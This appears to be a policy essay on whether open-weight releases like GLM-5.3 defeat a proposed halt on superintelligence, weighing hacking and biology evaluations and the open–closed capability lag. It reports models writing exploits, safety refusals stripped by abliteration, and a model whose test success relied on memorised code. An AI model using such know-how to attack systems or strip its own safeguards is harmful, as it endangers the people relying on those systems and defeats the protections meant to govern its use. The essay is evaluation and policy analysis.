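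*Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports Anthropic's finding that GLM-5.3 wrote complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. Working with human researchers, GLM-5.3 also found unknown flaws in a browser and combined them to read files from the computer of anyone who visited a malicious web page. The smaller GLM-5.3-Flash turned two known flaws into a working Chrome exploit with 20 minutes of human attention and $20.40 of computing. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in these results, but independent evidence points the same way. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 could use security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users to build working attacks for roughly $1,000 each.

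Other tests show how much the result depends on the method. The security company Irregular gave GLM-5.3 thirteen simulated multi-stage attacks, and it completed three at least once. This was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). In a separate test, GLM-5.3 had to find flaws Irregular had planted in open-source code. In about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined, the model was helped by code it remembered from training, so the test overstated its ability to find new flaws.

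In November, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3 matched or beat five closed models from Google, xAI and OpenAI at finding planted flaws in web applications. The security firm A Security ran every model inside its own attack system, and costs and speeds would vary with another setup, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test*. Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months*, combined several tests and still put GLM-5.3 well behind the leading closed models.

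Experts disagreed about how worried to be. In August OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open models with near-frontier hacking skills would "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* suggests that the alarm may be exaggerated, citing Kimi K3's failure to run its own code on any target in ExploitBench. Anthropic's later result for GLM-5.3 makes that evidence less reassuring.

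Open models probably can't yet break into Zero Energy, the simulated network in AISI's hardest test. It has stronger defences than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted attack route. In results published on December 1, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median successful run with GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). OpenAI's safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. Since GPT-5.6 Sol failed even with these advantages, GLM-5.3 would probably fail too, but AISI has not reported testing an open model on Zero Energy.

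Attackers can therefore already use open models to do expensive damage, especially to organisations with poor security. Whether that is catastrophic in Barnett's sense depends on what such attacks could do to hospitals, power stations and similar targets. When AISI tested GPT-5.5 in the spring, no model had completed AISI's simulated attack on an industrial control system. On this evidence, Barnett's assumption looks reasonable for hacking, though with less margin than a year ago.

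### Biology and AI research

There is less evidence on biology, and it is less reassuring. The nonprofit SaferAI found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on hacking and biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. The model refused none of the tasks, including biology tasks that could serve either medicine or weapons. Such tests can't show whether a beginner who followed the model's answers could do the laboratory work.

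OpenAI's test of gpt-oss remains one of the most thorough public attempts to find out how dangerous an open model could become in biology, but that model dates from August 2025. Open models have since caught up with closed ones that their makers considered risky. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rates the model about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, from December 2025. (CAISI puts it level with Claude Opus 4.6 only in hacking, though the National Law Review reported this as an overall finding.) As a precaution, OpenAI has treated its leading models since mid-2025, including GPT-5.2, as possibly "High" in biology, a level it judged that gpt-oss did not reach. If that precaution was sensible for a model that OpenAI can monitor, it is hard to be confident that GLM-5.2 is harmless. Barnett's assumption is weakest here. Ding and Anderson report that Tencent's Yao Shunyu expects models'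 biological ability to reach a harmful level soon.

The model capability that matters most for a halt on superintelligence is AI research. Running a model that could do it well would speed up algorithmic progress without a large training run that inspectors could find. In July, Clark's newsletter Import AI (2026) described Kimi K3 as showing "early signs of AI R&D", with scores that matched or trailed those of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but also as brittle in places.

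METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures the length of the tasks a model can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long they take a human. A reader's comment under *How far behind are open models* gives METR's result for Kimi K2 in November 2025 as 58 minutes, about the same as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a closed model nine months older. At an 80% success rate, Kimi K2's result was 15 minutes. Open models have improved a great deal since, but a research project takes weeks or months. The best PostTrainBench scores that Clark reported came from a closed model, Opus 5. So there is no public evidence that a released model can carry out AI research by itself, but few published tests would have shown it if one could.

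### Three criteria for a decisive release

A release would be decisive if it defeated the purpose of a halt even when every government enforced the halt well. Barnett's definition and the limits in the draft agreement suggest checking what the model can do, whether people can run it on unmonitored hardware, and how much a small amount of post-training could improve it. The release is decisive if people can run the model unmonitored and it is dangerous either as published or after training small enough to hide.

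Which of a model's abilities matter depends on what the halt is meant to prevent, and a high score on a general benchmark isn't enough to show that a model has them. If the aim is to prevent superintelligence, testers could give the model the sixteen H100s that the draft agreement lets a private owner keep, leave it to work for several months, and see whether it finds ways to train much better models within the agreement's limits. If the aim is to prevent mass killing, they would need to know whether the model could take a beginner through every stage of making a weapon.

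**Whether it runs on unmonitored hardware.** Almost every leading open model can run on unmonitored hardware, at least in compressed form, so this criterion alone rules out few models. But some dangers depend more than others on the number of copies running. One copy is enough to explain how to make a pathogen, while automated research needs many copies working at once, plus chips for their experiments. Sixteen chips would run perhaps a hundred agents. A monitored limit on chips therefore protects better against a model that does AI research than against one that gives biological advice.

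Testing only the published version of a model is not enough, because Barnett's definition includes models that someone could modify. Testers should first remove the refusals and then train the model on the dangerous skill, using as much computation as a violator could hide. The draft's limit on post-training, 10^23 FLOP, is a sensible minimum for this test. Even then, a better post-training method might appear after the release, so publishing a model that only just passed would be unwise.

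GLM-5.3 is a good test case because many people have examined it. It has serious hacking abilities but trails the closed models that broke into Zero Energy. Nobody has shown that it can do AI research on its own. The best evidence on biology is about its predecessor, GLM-5.2, and is inconclusive.

GLM-5.3-Flash, which wrote the Chrome exploit, clearly meets the hardware criterion because it fits on three H100s. Z.ai reserved its most sensitive hacking functions for verified users, as Baptista and Chen reported, but the company can enforce this only on its own service. Anthropic's researchers weakened the published model's refusals with a simple technique called abliteration, and the model could still do most normal tasks.

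GLM-5.3 is most concerning for what it suggests about post-training. Z.ai built it on GLM-5.2's base model and attributes all of the improvement to post-training, according to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026). In an Anthropic test that required taking full control of a program by exploiting its flaws, GLM-5.2 never succeeded. GLM-5.3, which Z.ai announced two months later, succeeded in 4% of tasks. OpenAI's work on gpt-oss had suggested that post-training adds little hacking skill to a model that its developer has already trained thoroughly, but GLM-5.3 suggests that this isn't true of every base model.

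Z.ai described its method as "scaling" post-training, which implies a lot of computation. If the run used more than 10^23 FLOP, the draft agreement would have forbidden it, and inspectors might have found it. If it used less, a private owner of sixteen H100s could have repeated it in about ten weeks. For a halt, whether the run exceeded that limit matters more than GLM-5.3's score on any benchmark.

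On this evidence, the release of GLM-5.3 has not put a halt on superintelligence out of reach. This conclusion is less certain for biological weapons, because the tests that would settle it are missing. It also gives little indication of what the next release would do.

### How much time a lag would leave

If closed models reach a dangerous ability first, the lag of open models gives governments time to react. AISI puts that lag at four to seven months, which is short compared with most international negotiations. The dates below use the ability to break into a hardened network as a stand-in for a dangerous ability, though it is not catastrophic in itself and the lag may be different for other skills. They start on September 3, 2026, when OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra, according to AFP.

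| Event | With a 4-month lag | With a 7-month lag |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI begins to release GPT-6 Astra | September 3, 2026 | September 3, 2026 |
| AISI publishes the Zero Energy result | December 1, 2026 | December 1, 2026 |
| A comparable open model appears | January 3, 2027 | April 3, 2027 |
| Time left after AISI's result | 33 days | 123 days |

Almost three months passed before the public learned what GPT-6 Astra could do on this test. The draft agreement would give owners of large groups of chips 120 days to move them into monitored facilities. If every government had signed it on December 1, that period would end on March 31, 2027. The open model would appear well before then on the shorter lag and three days after on the longer one. Governments could ban publication much faster than owners could move chips, though they would first have to agree on the ban. Governments may also know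 of a danger before the public does, because AISI often tests models before launch.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre reached a similar estimate. Help Net Security reports that Peter Haigh, the centre's deputy technology chief, expects open models with hacking skills comparable to Astra's during 2027 and advised organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. The timing also fits what happened after April 2026, as GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos Preview on ExploitBench between four and five months after AISI reported on that model.

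Several things could make the lag longer. Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot have begun to hold back weights or reduce their models' hacking skills, and China may tighten its export rules. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania, told AFP in an article carried by Dawn that if governments see Mythos-level models as risky, China won't want them to be open either. Closed companies are also restricting access to their strongest models, which gives competitors less material for distillation. The Decoder suggests that heavy use of distillation may explain why Kimi K3 was so much worse at writing exploits than expected from its general scores.

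Other things could shorten the lag. AISI put it at six to ten months in 2025 and four to seven in 2026, and Z.ai needed only two months of post-training to produce GLM-5.3. If American companies slowed down and Chinese ones did not, the gap would close. According to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), AISI said in December that it saw no evidence that the acceleration in hacking ability would slow down, so closed models may take less time to reach the next dangerous level of ability than they took to reach the last. If someone stole the weights of a closed model that reached it and posted them online, there would be no lag.
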